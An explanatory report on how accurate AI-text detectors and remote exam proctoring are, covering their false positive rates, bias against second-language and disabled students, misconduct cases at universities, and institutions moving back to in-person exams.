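Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through Turnitin, some written entirely by humans, some entirely by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and some a mixture. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Turnitin flagged none of the human essays, but its percentages were unreliable. They were often too high when 15% to 40% of the words came from an LLM, and consistently too low when 70% to 100% did. Turnitin's Josh Johnston responded that the scores move in the right direction. They do, but an instructor whose course allows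 AI to write a fifth of an essay would still struggle to tell from a score of 35% whether a student had exceeded the limit.

Detectors did worse in a test of 192 texts, including work by students learning English. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* reports that Originality.ai was 69% accurate and Turnitin 61% at sorting the texts into human, AI and hybrid. Sorting into three categories is harder than sorting into two, since guessing would get only a third right. Most of the difficulty was with hybrids. Turnitin identified 31% of them as hybrid, and Originality.ai only 2%. Both tools also did worse on scientific writing than on the humanities, according to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026).

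Detectors also flag text that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on the course. An instructor who forbids all AI might want these flags, but one who allows grammar help would see students flagged for doing what the rules permit. Pangram labels AI-assisted text separately, but an instructor has to notice the label and know what it means.

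Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found that they agreed on 88.2%. Of the 500 articles that Pangram labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote those articles, so the comparison can't show which tool was right.

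### When the LLM is new

A classifier learns from the LLMs that existed when its developer trained it, but AI companies now release new ones every few weeks. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how much this affects detection. They took 4,000 abstracts from 2009 to 2018 from a leading scientific journal and had each of 23 LLM versions produce its own version of every abstract. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these LLMs between June 2023 and August 2026.

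The researchers trained their own detectors and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on text from the same LLM they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of the AI versions across the 23 LLMs. The researchers then trained detectors only on a company's earlier LLMs, as is usually necessary when a new one comes out. Detection stayed above 85% for 18 of the 20 LLMs they could test this way, but fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for the newest LLM, which was from Meta. Detection dropped sharply when a release used a noticeably different vocabulary, rather than declining gradually.

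Training a detector for every LLM and running them all catches more AI text, but it also flags more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno flagged an abstract if any one of their 23 detectors did, and caught nearly every AI version. But they also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged 1%. An instructor who runs an essay through several detectors and acts on any positive result raises the false positive rate in the same way, with fewer detectors.

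Another study's tests included Pangram, the most accurate product in the Chicago test. Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of AI-written versions it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for the newest LLM. It missed 45.2% of AI-written versions in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences.

The same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, caught every plain AI passage in Epoch AI's test. The most likely reason for the difference is the task. Epoch AI's LLMs came up with their own content and wrote about 500 words, while the LLMs in this study reworded a scientist's content in a paragraph of at most 250 words. The second task is closer to what happens when a student knows what to say and has an LLM write it. Epoch AI also used a different set of LLMs, so the task may not account for the whole gap. Pangram had retired version 3.3.2 by the time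 the paper came out in October 2026.

### Short answers and program code

Shorter texts give detectors less evidence to work with. OpenAI warned that its classifier was "very unreliable" on texts under 1,000 characters (around 170 words). Turnitin requires at least 300 words, which excludes a good deal of online coursework. Essays in the Helsinki MOOC averaged only 230 tokens, counting punctuation marks, even after ChatGPT's arrival had made them longer.

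Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. Originality.ai refused to score some of them. GPTZero missed 12% of the short Amazon reviews and 17% of the short restaurant reviews written by Claude Opus 4, and wrongly flagged up to 3.3% of human passages, depending on the genre. Pangram missed 1.5% of the same Amazon reviews and none of the restaurant reviews, but wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews. These results are impressive for such short texts, but they may not apply to short quiz answers, because a review has more room for personality than an answer to "What does a temperature sensor do?" Detectors are no use for multiple-choice or numerical answers, because there is no writing to examine.

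Weber-Wulff and colleagues describe a 2023 study that tested six detectors on 226,500 pairs of human and ChatGPT code samples and concluded that ChatGPT's code was even harder to detect than its prose. OpenAI also called its own classifier unreliable on code. Programming languages have strict rules and conventions, so good code is predictable whoever writes it. A beginner's exercise that asks for the average of a list has only a few sensible solutions, and a learner and an LLM may well write the same four lines.

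The tests by Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Nakajima and Mizuno all used ordinary prose, so their low error rates can't be assumed to apply to programming courses. Detectors may have improved on code as they have on prose, but there is much less evidence of it, and staff on a programming MOOC have little reason to trust a detector's score.

### Can human markers tell?

The best evidence on markers comes from *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024), a study at the University of Reading in England. In summer 2023, the researchers submitted GPT-4's answers to real psychology degree exams, which students took at home without supervision, much as they would in an online course. The researchers used accounts that the university had set up for 33 invented students, and they left the answers unedited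 except for formatting and removing a few reference lists. The markers did not know about the experiment, but most knew that students might use ChatGPT, and the usual misconduct guidance told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true.

The researchers counted a script as detected if a marker flagged it for any kind of poor practice, whether or not the marker mentioned AI.

| Exam | Scripts by students | Scripts by GPT-4 | GPT-4 scripts flagged |
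|---|---|---|---|
| First year, short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Third year, essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts, so 94% went unnoticed. Only two of the flags mentioned AI, and counting only those, 97% went unnoticed. None of the 17 essays was flagged, although the system used for essays also checked them for matches with other sources.

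On average, the AI scripts scored a little over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts, where a class is ten marks wide. Only 16% of student scripts scored higher than the median AI script in the same exam. GPT-4 did well except on the third-year essay, where its marks were towards the bottom of the range, but three scripts are too few to show that final-year work is safer.

With 63 scripts in one department, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, which is low even at the upper end. The markers' false positive rate is unknown, because some of the 1,134 student scripts probably came from an LLM too and nobody knows which. The markers were reading to grade, and people looking for AI writing might do better, but today's LLMs also write better than GPT-4 did.

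Experience with chatbots seems to help people recognise AI text. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for their own writing recognise it accurately. They also point out that expert readers cannot read all the writing that institutions need to screen. This is a particular problem in a MOOC, where the readers are usually other learners, who may never have seen a classmate's earlier work and have only a marking guide to help them.

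## Can a detector's score justify an accusation of cheating?

A score alone can't justify an accusation. Even an accurate detector flags some honest writers, and the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how many learners used AI, which an instructor doesn't know. A score can still be a good reason to look more closely at a piece of work. Universities disagree about whether that benefit is worth the risk.

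### How many flags are wrong?

Suppose learners hand in 10,000 pieces of work and the detector has a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%. These figures are close to the 84.2% and 0.7% that Turnitin found in its own tests, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*.

| | If 20% of the work is AI-written | If 2% is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written pieces | 2,000 | 200 |
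| Human-written pieces | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Right flags | 1,700 | 170 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95.5% | 63% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, there is much less AI writing to catch and slightly more honest work to flag by mistake, so more than a third of the flags are wrong. If p is the share of work that is AI-written, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

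share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When AI writing is rare, a low false positive rate matters far more than a high detection rate. In the 2% column, detecting every AI-written submission would raise the share of correct flags to only 67%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 95%. But an instructor can't tell which column describes the course. Between 2% and 12% of learners admit to handing in AI work, and the true share is probably higher.

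Even a correct flag shows only that AI wrote some of the text, which the course may allow. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some form of AI. With AI use that common, some of it must have been within the rules.

An honest learner's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each piece of work they submit. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who submits ten honest pieces has about a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent, or about 96 in every 1,000 such learners.

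If the errors depend on a learner's writing style instead, fewer people are at risk, but the evidence against them looks stronger. In the extreme case, ten people would receive all of the 100 or so false flags on those learners' 10,000 pieces, and an instructor would probably treat ten flags in a row as overwhelming proof.

*AI and academic misconduct*, by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, summarises the case of an autistic student. Detection software had flagged an earlier essay, and the university had agreed that the student did not use AI. When the software flagged another essay, a panel gave it zero. The student complained to the OIA, and the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

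### Whom do detectors flag by mistake?

Most of the concern about second-language writers goes back to one Stanford University study. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

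The researchers attributed the false positives to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their text more predictable. To test this, they had ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays with ones that sounded more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%.

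The study was small, as the researchers acknowledged, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an LLM from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in age, task and where the essays came from, so first language may not explain the whole gap. People still cite the 61% figure in arguments about current products. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) uses it against the detectors that British universities run today.

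The company behind the detector GPTZero says version 5.0 flagged none of the same 91 essays. That is a large improvement, but the essays have been public since 2023, and the company may have used them or very similar essays in development. Even with no errors in 91 essays, the detector's true false-positive rate could still be about 3%.

Larger studies have found a smaller and less consistent bias. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of them learning English. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the English learners' essays, but the difference met the researchers' thresholds for both statistical significance and size in only four. Two of those four had done worse than guessing on a test with both human and AI essays. The best of the 16 gave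 English learners and other students almost identical average scores.

This suggests that accurate detectors can be fair, though Stowe and colleagues did not test Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. Their main analysis also held perplexity constant, which could hide some of the bias if perplexity causes it. The detectors were more likely to flag non-White English learners than White ones, a difference that the averages for English learners don't show.

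*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with the same manuscripts after correction by a native-speaking editor, so the author and content stayed the same. On the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. If non-native phrasing were the whole problem, editing should have lowered the rates, but it cut one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

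The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show how large the gap between the two groups is. But it shows that a writer's risk depends heavily on which detector a university uses, and that paying for a professional edit can increase that risk.

There may be no gap in Czech. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers, whose essays were less predictable than those of Czech schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so, and Czech's many word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes. The same method reproduced the original pattern on the Stanford essays, so the difference seems to come from the language or the writers rather than the measurement.

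Researchers still disagree about whether better training can remove the bias in English. Al Ali and colleagues found that current detectors work well without relying on perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors, like perplexity, largely measure how typical a text is, and that the bias can't be removed without weakening the detector. If that is right, a company can hide the problem by raising its detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more AI writing.

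*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticises research in this area for considering only the writer's identity as a source of unfairness. The conditions in which people write, such as a time limit, may matter too. If so, some of the gap between groups may come from differences in their writing tasks.

These disagreements matter a great deal in MOOCs, where many people write in a second language and a platform may apply one threshold to everybody. Suppose a detector's false positive rate is 1% for first-language writers and 3% for second-language writers, and 2% of the work in both groups is AI-written. At a detection rate of 85%, about 63% of the flags on first-language writers would be correct, but only 37% of the flags on second-language writers. If the groups were the same size, the overall false positive rate would be 2%, and the company could truthfully report that figure without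 anyone noticing the difference between the groups.

Second-language writers also have more legitimate reasons to use software. If a student writes an answer in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it, a detector will probably correctly flag the text as AI-generated, but whether the student cheated depends on what the course was assessing.

### Who switched detection off, and who kept it?

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee was one of the first universities to give detailed reasons for dropping a detector. In August 2023, four months after Turnitin launched its tool, Vanderbilt published *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). It had run 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022 and, according to Business Insider, estimated that a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. That estimate assumes people wrote all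 the papers, which was nearly true because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin’s AI detection feature* quotes other objections from Michael Coley, a technology consultant at Vanderbilt. He complained that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how its detector worked, and he worried about the privacy of student work held by an outside company. Northwestern University switched the tool off at around the same time. Oregon State University did the same in September 2023 after consulting Ecampus, its online campus, as it explains in *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023).

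The University of British Columbia never enabled the detector. In its *Winter 2023 Update* (2023), the university objected that instructors could not show students the result, which made it harder for students to answer an allegation or point out a mistake.

Later decisions have depended less on the error rate. Curtin University in Western Australia disabled the detector on all its campuses from 1 January 2026 and described the change in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) as "fostering trust and clarity". Its guide for educators assumes that staff can't reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work. When the University of Waterloo in Canada dropped the tool in September 2025, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gave the older reasons of unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English.

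The University of New England (UNE) in Australia had a different reason, which would hold even if detectors were perfect. It switched the detector off on 18 February 2026 because its new assessment system made the software unnecessary. Students may use AI freely in tasks meant for learning, and tasks that confirm what they know take place under controlled conditions.

The University of Melbourne kept Turnitin's detector. It argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free detectors rather than Turnitin's, and that critics wrongly assume a high score leads automatically to an allegation. Its staff must find other evidence before they make one. The university also points out that Turnitin included second-language writers when it trained the detector, but this does not measure how the detector performs on their writing. Langara College's *Generative AI and Academic Integrity in student work*,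 from Canada, likewise reminds staff not to use the tool as their only evidence.

### Mass referrals at Australian Catholic University

A rule against relying on the score alone works only if staff follow it. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said staff had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any based only on Turnitin's detector.

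Emails and documents that Bergin obtained suggest otherwise. The case against one paramedic student depended on a report attributing 84% of an essay to AI. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended. ACU's own staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, had advised caution with the detector.

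The delays also did harm. A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months to be cleared, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She believes this is partly why she was not offered one. The university abandoned the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

The quarter of cases that were dismissed is not a false positive rate, because it includes every kind of misconduct, not only AI use. Staff may also have dismissed some cases for lack of proof when the student had used AI, and may have upheld others when the student had not.

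### What an ombudsman and a court decided

On 15 July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six complaints about AI, as Times Higher Education reported in *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). Universities lost mainly because of how they handled the evidence.

In one complaint to the OIA, a panel had recorded that an international student admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase. According to the transcript, the student had admitted only to using Google to find synonyms, because English was not their first language. The OIA also criticised the university for not asking whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It partly upheld the complaint, but accepted a separate finding that the student had had too much help from another person.

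Another university relied on an oral examination, or viva, without first showing the student any of the evidence. The examiners asked about the subject but gave the student no chance to explain how they had written the assignment. The student said they had forgotten much of the assignment since handing it in, and the OIA upheld the complaint. In a third case, a student blamed false references in their work on poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university could not show that it had considered them, and it settled by offering to look at the case again.

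The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners in a viva that they had used AI in their dissertation. The university required students to declare AI use, and the student had not. A confession is much better evidence than a detector's score, because only the student knows for certain whether they used AI.

A New York court took a similar approach in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). A first-year student with autism had received a Turnitin score of 100% for a history essay he wrote with help from a tutor in a university support programme. He denied using AI and submitted reports from two other detectors, both of which gave a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. Adelphi University found against him, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and then rejected his appeal.

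On 28 January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. She did so because the professor who reported him had later written an email that undermined the allegation, and because the university had not let him choose his adviser and had ignored his evidence. She also objected that the same official had issued the decision and ruled on the appeal.

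The judge did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. She faulted the university for ignoring the two other reports, but that doesn't mean those reports were reliable. A panel learns little from detectors of unknown quality that disagree with each other. Under her ruling, though, a university in this position can't consider only the detector that supports its case.

### What counts as proof

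Universities usually decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means a panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke the rules. The burden of proof is on the university, not the student, according to both the OIA's *Casework note* and the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*.

In the 2% example, a flag is right 63% of the time, which seems to meet this standard if it is taken literally. But a university that punished everyone the detector flagged would punish 98 innocent people along with 170 who had used AI. The 63% also depends on two numbers that no panel has, the share of AI work in that course and the false positive rate for writers like the accused student. A percentage alone also gives the student nothing specific to answer.

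Other evidence can change the odds a great deal. The arithmetic is easiest with odds in place of percentages:

odds after = odds before × (share of AI users who would produce this evidence ÷ share of honest learners who would)

A flag multiplies the odds that a student used AI by 85 ÷ 1, or 85. In the 2% example, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to about 1.7 to 1. If 70% of AI users and 10% of honest learners can't explain their essay in a viva, a flagged student who fails has odds of about 12 to 1, or a 92% chance, of having used AI, and one who passes has a 37% chance. These viva figures are invented, but they show why the conditions of the viva matter. If nerves, a second language or a delay of several months made 35% of honest learners fail, a failure would raise the chance only to 78%. The OIA advises universities to take the delay into account.

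Running the essay through a second detector adds much less evidence, because two detectors that respond to the same features of the writing will often make the same mistake.

The University of Melbourne lists other evidence, including false references, unusual file metadata, leftover chatbot text, and a marked difference from the student's earlier work. Leftover text such as "regenerate" is hard to explain innocently. A change in style is weaker evidence, since students improve and get help from tutors, and in a MOOC there may be no earlier work to compare. The OIA adds notes and drafts, and says that students should see all the evidence, including the detector's report, before any meeting.

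### Is a detector still worth having?

One argument for detectors is that they deter cheating. In the British student poll, 42% said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI. But that risk also discourages uses that instructors allow, such as having a concept explained, and it probably has the most effect on cautious students who were least likely to cheat.

A second argument is that a score gives an instructor a reason to talk to a student. Melbourne lets staff ask students how they did an assignment, but tells them not to make allegations at that stage. An honest student who is falsely flagged then faces an awkward conversation instead of a mark of zero. Aformeziem wants universities to go further and stop using detectors as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated them.

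Instructors without a detector still have suspicions, and these may be no fairer than a detector's score. The University of Sydney describes markers who gave genuine work lower grades for being "too perfect". At ACU, students were still complaining online about accusations in September 2025, six months after the university dropped its detector.

The strongest practical objection is staff time. In a reply to a reader, Aformeziem accepted that oral examinations and staged submissions cost more per student, and said this is why universities turned to detection software. But a detector saves time only if nobody checks its results. In the example with 20% AI work, it flags 1,780 pieces, and a 15-minute conversation about each would take 445 hours. A degree course might find some of that time, but a MOOC with a handful of staff and thousands of learners could not. It would have to ignore most of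 the flags or withhold certificates based on the score alone.

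## Does remote proctoring make online exams trustworthy?

Remote proctoring lets an institution watch candidates during the exam, whereas AI detectors analyse the finished text. Proctoring probably deters some people from cheating, but it is much less clear that it catches those who cheat anyway. Two large examining bodies have decided to send most of their candidates back to test centres.

### What each layer is meant to establish

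Most proctoring systems combine several layers, though some colleges buy only one or two.

| Layer | What it involves | What it is meant to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The candidate holds an identity card up to the webcam | The person at the desk is the one who registered |
| Browser restrictions | The exam fills the screen, and other tabs and programs stay closed | The candidate is not looking up answers on the exam computer |
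| Recording | The webcam, microphone and screen capture run throughout | Staff can check afterwards what happened |
| Automated flagging | Software scores each recording for unusual behaviour | Which recordings need a closer look |
| Human review | A person watches the flagged parts | Whether there is a case to investigate |

An identity check verifies more than a password does. But even all five layers together don't establish that the candidate worked alone, because the browser and camera may miss a second device, a wearable or an AI agent.

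Where a university runs proctoring carefully, the process continues after human review. According to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring*, its reviewers only report possible fraud. The examination board then investigates and decides, using the report and the recording.

Automated flagging does the most to make proctoring practical, since nobody has time to watch every recording. Proctorio, a widely used product, gives each candidate a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more counts as high and 35 or less as low. The level combines measures such as head and eye movement, background noise, copying and pasting, and leaving the room, and the instructor can change the weight of each before, during or after the exam. Changing the weights can therefore change whether a recording is rated suspicious. The software also counts "abnormalities", which are differences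 between a candidate's behaviour and the group's average.

### A test with staged cheating

Researchers can't measure how often flagging works in a real exam because they don't know who cheated. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, therefore staged the cheating in 2021 at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to sit a test on a first-year course they had already taken. Six agreed to cheat, using methods they chose themselves, and could discuss their plans with one another. Five acted nervously to test whether the software mistook nerves for cheating. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

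In a test of Proctorio with six students assigned to cheat and 24 assigned to be honest, the software flagged none of them. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student.

The researchers then wrote two stricter sets of weights for the software, knowing who had cheated. This put three of the six cheats in the most suspicious fifth of the class, up from one. The technical university in Eindhoven recommends that staff always review that fifth by hand, but the reviewers had cleared both of the added cheats. Finally, the researchers tried to build a separate profile to expose each cheat. No combination of weights worked for three of the six, so Proctorio probably hadn't collected the evidence needed to expose them.

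Human review was a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the reviewers used the software's suspicion levels to decide how closely to look. They watched a recording in full only if its level was above 30, clicked through the peaks if it was between 21 and 30, and otherwise made a spot check. All of them found full recordings so dull that they ended up clicking on the highlights. Reviewers were therefore unlikely to catch cheating that the software had missed.

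With only six cheats, none of them caught, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 40%. The true false positive rate could be as high as 12%, even though there were no false alarms among the 24 honest students. The cheats were also computer science students who had time to prepare and were told to concentrate on technical methods, so ordinary candidates might cheat less successfully. However, an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect low-tech cheating.

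Suppose the reviewers' results held in an exam taken by 1,000 people, 100 of whom cheated. Reviewers would catch one cheat in six and wrongly suspect one honest candidate in 24, so they would report about 17 cheats and 38 honest people. Fewer than a third of their suspicions would be right. Each rate depends on a single student, so the example only supports treating a reviewer's suspicion as cautiously as a detector's score.

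A Proctorio spokesperson disputed the experiment's weight and pointed to three other studies with a "more robust sample size", according to Motherboard, a technology news site. Motherboard found that none was a controlled experiment. The studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate how much students cheated, which can provide some evidence about deterrence but can't show how many cheats the software catches.

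The product and the tools candidates can use to evade it have both changed since 2021. Only another test with staged cheating could show whether detection has improved. A university about to sign a proctoring contract could run one inexpensively, ideally with a few hundred students from several subjects.

### Does proctoring work as a deterrent?

Most of the Twente students thought proctoring would discourage cheating, even though it had failed to catch those of them who cheated. Bergmans and colleagues compared proctoring to "taking a placebo", which helps because people believe in it.

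Independent evidence supports some deterrent effect. Exam scores fell when two American online courses added webcams, and a stern warning reduced cheating in the MOOC experiment of 2014–15. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* found no convincing evidence that online proctored exams led to more cheating than exams with an invigilator in the room. In records from a Dutch economics programme, grades in courses with online proctored exams were still closely related to students' human capital, the characteristics that normally predict performance. A search for suspicious grade patterns also did not show an increase in cheating.

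These results are encouraging, but they come from a time when candidates could get help only from friends, websites or notes. Grades can also track ability even when cheating is common, as with the unsupervised exams of spring 2020. And if proctoring deters cheating because candidates believe they will be caught, it will deter less as they learn from each other how rarely that happens. The Dutch study can't show how much this effect has weakened by 2026.

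### Whom does the software flag?

Honest candidates are more at risk if they look or sound different from the rest of the group, since an abnormality is a difference from the group. A student who has a tic, reads questions aloud because of dyslexia, or looks away from the screen to think may move or speak more than average. Head and eye movement counts towards the suspicion level by default, so a disability that affects either could raise it in every exam. The errors would then repeatedly affect the same people, as with writing style and AI detectors.

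The Twente test offers slight reassurance, because the software flagged none of the five students who acted nervously. But a sample of five is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 45%, and acting nervous for an hour is not the same as having a disability. Proctorio also marked noise as abnormal for students in noisy places, and marked many honest students for an unusual screen resolution. Neither mark was enough for the software to flag them as suspicious, but a student who shares a small flat is more likely to be marked for noise than one with a private study.

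Skin tone can matter because the software has to find a face before it can estimate which way the face is pointing. Researchers at the University of Louisville reported in 2022 that proctoring software there flagged Black students and students with darker skin for review significantly more often than others, and that women with the darkest skin were the most affected. The study compared flag rates rather than error rates, but there is no good reason to think that those students cheated more. A college can easily check for the same problem by comparing flag rates across groups in its own exams. To check for disability bias, it would also need to know which flagged students had adjustments in place, and many students never disclose a disability.

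### How many remote exams does anyone supervise?

Britain has unusually good figures on online exams, although they mostly describe campus universities, not online courses. For *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, Newton and Draper (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 133 universities in June 2024. They asked about exams in 2023/24 that counted towards a grade and that students took online with no invigilator physically present. Not every university answered every question, so the denominators vary between percentages.

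| What the universities reported | Universities counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set remote online exams | 119 | 93 | 78% |
| Used proctoring or a lockdown browser for at least some of those exams | 90 | 23 | 26% |
| Proctored all of those exams | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Had no plans to reduce the number of remote exams | 67 | 47 | 70% |
| Mentioned generative AI in the policy for those exams | 60 | 17 | 28% |

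Among universities with remote exams, the 10% figure counts only those that proctored every remote exam, while about a quarter used some form of proctoring or lockdown browser. The 70% figure probably understates how many meant to continue, because only two of the 13 universities that planned cuts planned to stop.

Altogether, 68 universities reported 16,744 unproctored exams, an average of 246 each. The true total was higher, because many central offices did not know about exams that departments ran themselves, and the requests went out before summer resits.

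Newton and Draper's strongest criticism is that many universities ban things they do nothing to prevent. Of the 60 policies they read, 39 contained such a ban on something that would easily raise a student's mark, such as using the internet or talking to a friend. They call this a "forbidden fruit" clause. Students who obey it can expect lower marks than classmates who don't, while those who disobey have to live with the worry. Newton and Draper call this a no-win situation that universities have created knowingly, probably to save money and perhaps because online exams seem more flexible and inclusive.

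They object to unsupervised remote online exams that count towards a degree. They accept an unsupervised remote quiz that gives practice and feedback without counting towards a grade, and an invigilated online exam that does count.

### The call for a ban

In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange published a report by Newton that presented the argument to the general public. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026), Newton wants universities to end unsupervised remote exams immediately and return to in-person assessment. He also wants training standards for university teachers, and degree classifications detailed enough to show what a graduate has learned. In a foreword, the former business secretary Vince Cable accepted remote exams only if they are "fully secure".

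Newton's survey supports the claim that unsupervised exams were common, but its figures were already two years old when the report came out, and some were reported inaccurately. Times Higher Education wrote that around a third of universities' policies for these exams don't mention generative AI, but in the original paper two-thirds didn't. In a more recent figure from the report, 55% of students said they had taken remote online exams as part of their assessment.

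Universities UK, which represents 142 universities, did not take up the proposed ban in its response. 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, in Chinese, agreeing that students, employers and the public must be able to trust degrees. The spokesperson said that universities encourage responsible use of AI and have well-developed policies for students who break the rules. This does not answer Newton's main point, since such policies are of little use where a university cannot detect rule-breaking.

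The e-Assessment Association, which has an interest in digital exams, gave a better reply. Its *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* accepts that remote exams without effective safeguards are vulnerable, and that telling students not to use AI is not credible where nobody can enforce it. But the association opposes a general return to older methods and prefers better training and a wider range of assessments. The disagreement is largely about whether remote safeguards can be good enough, and the Twente experiment, though small, favours Newton's view so far.

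The Office for Students, England's regulator, moved in Newton's direction in November. Its new guidance assumes that secure or closed assessment is likely to be the best way to confirm what students know, according to McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator urged universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams. Universities that fail to meet its requirements could face sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026), but the regulator has not banned online exams.

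McVitty found the guidance hard to argue with but not very helpful. Most universities have little money for redesigning assessment, and she thought they needed advice on how to do it more than a reminder that they should. Within a week, a provost told Times Higher Education that going back to in-person exams was ‘the worst thing we could do’, because exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills. That is a fair criticism of some exams, but candidates in a supervised test centre can use a computer, and even an approved AI tool, while an invigilator checks who they are and what else they have open.

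### Back to the test centre

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students worldwide, has largely withdrawn the remotely invigilated exams it introduced during the pandemic so that people could still qualify. It stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025, and since March 2026 candidates have had to sit its scheduled exams in a test centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives "concerns around the ongoing security of remote exams" as the reason. Exceptions cover countries without a test centre and, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), circumstances such as medical needs.

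ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that safeguards could no longer keep up with the sophistication of cheating, particularly where AI was involved, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. The law firm Kingsley Napley reports that ACCA spoke of a "tipping point".

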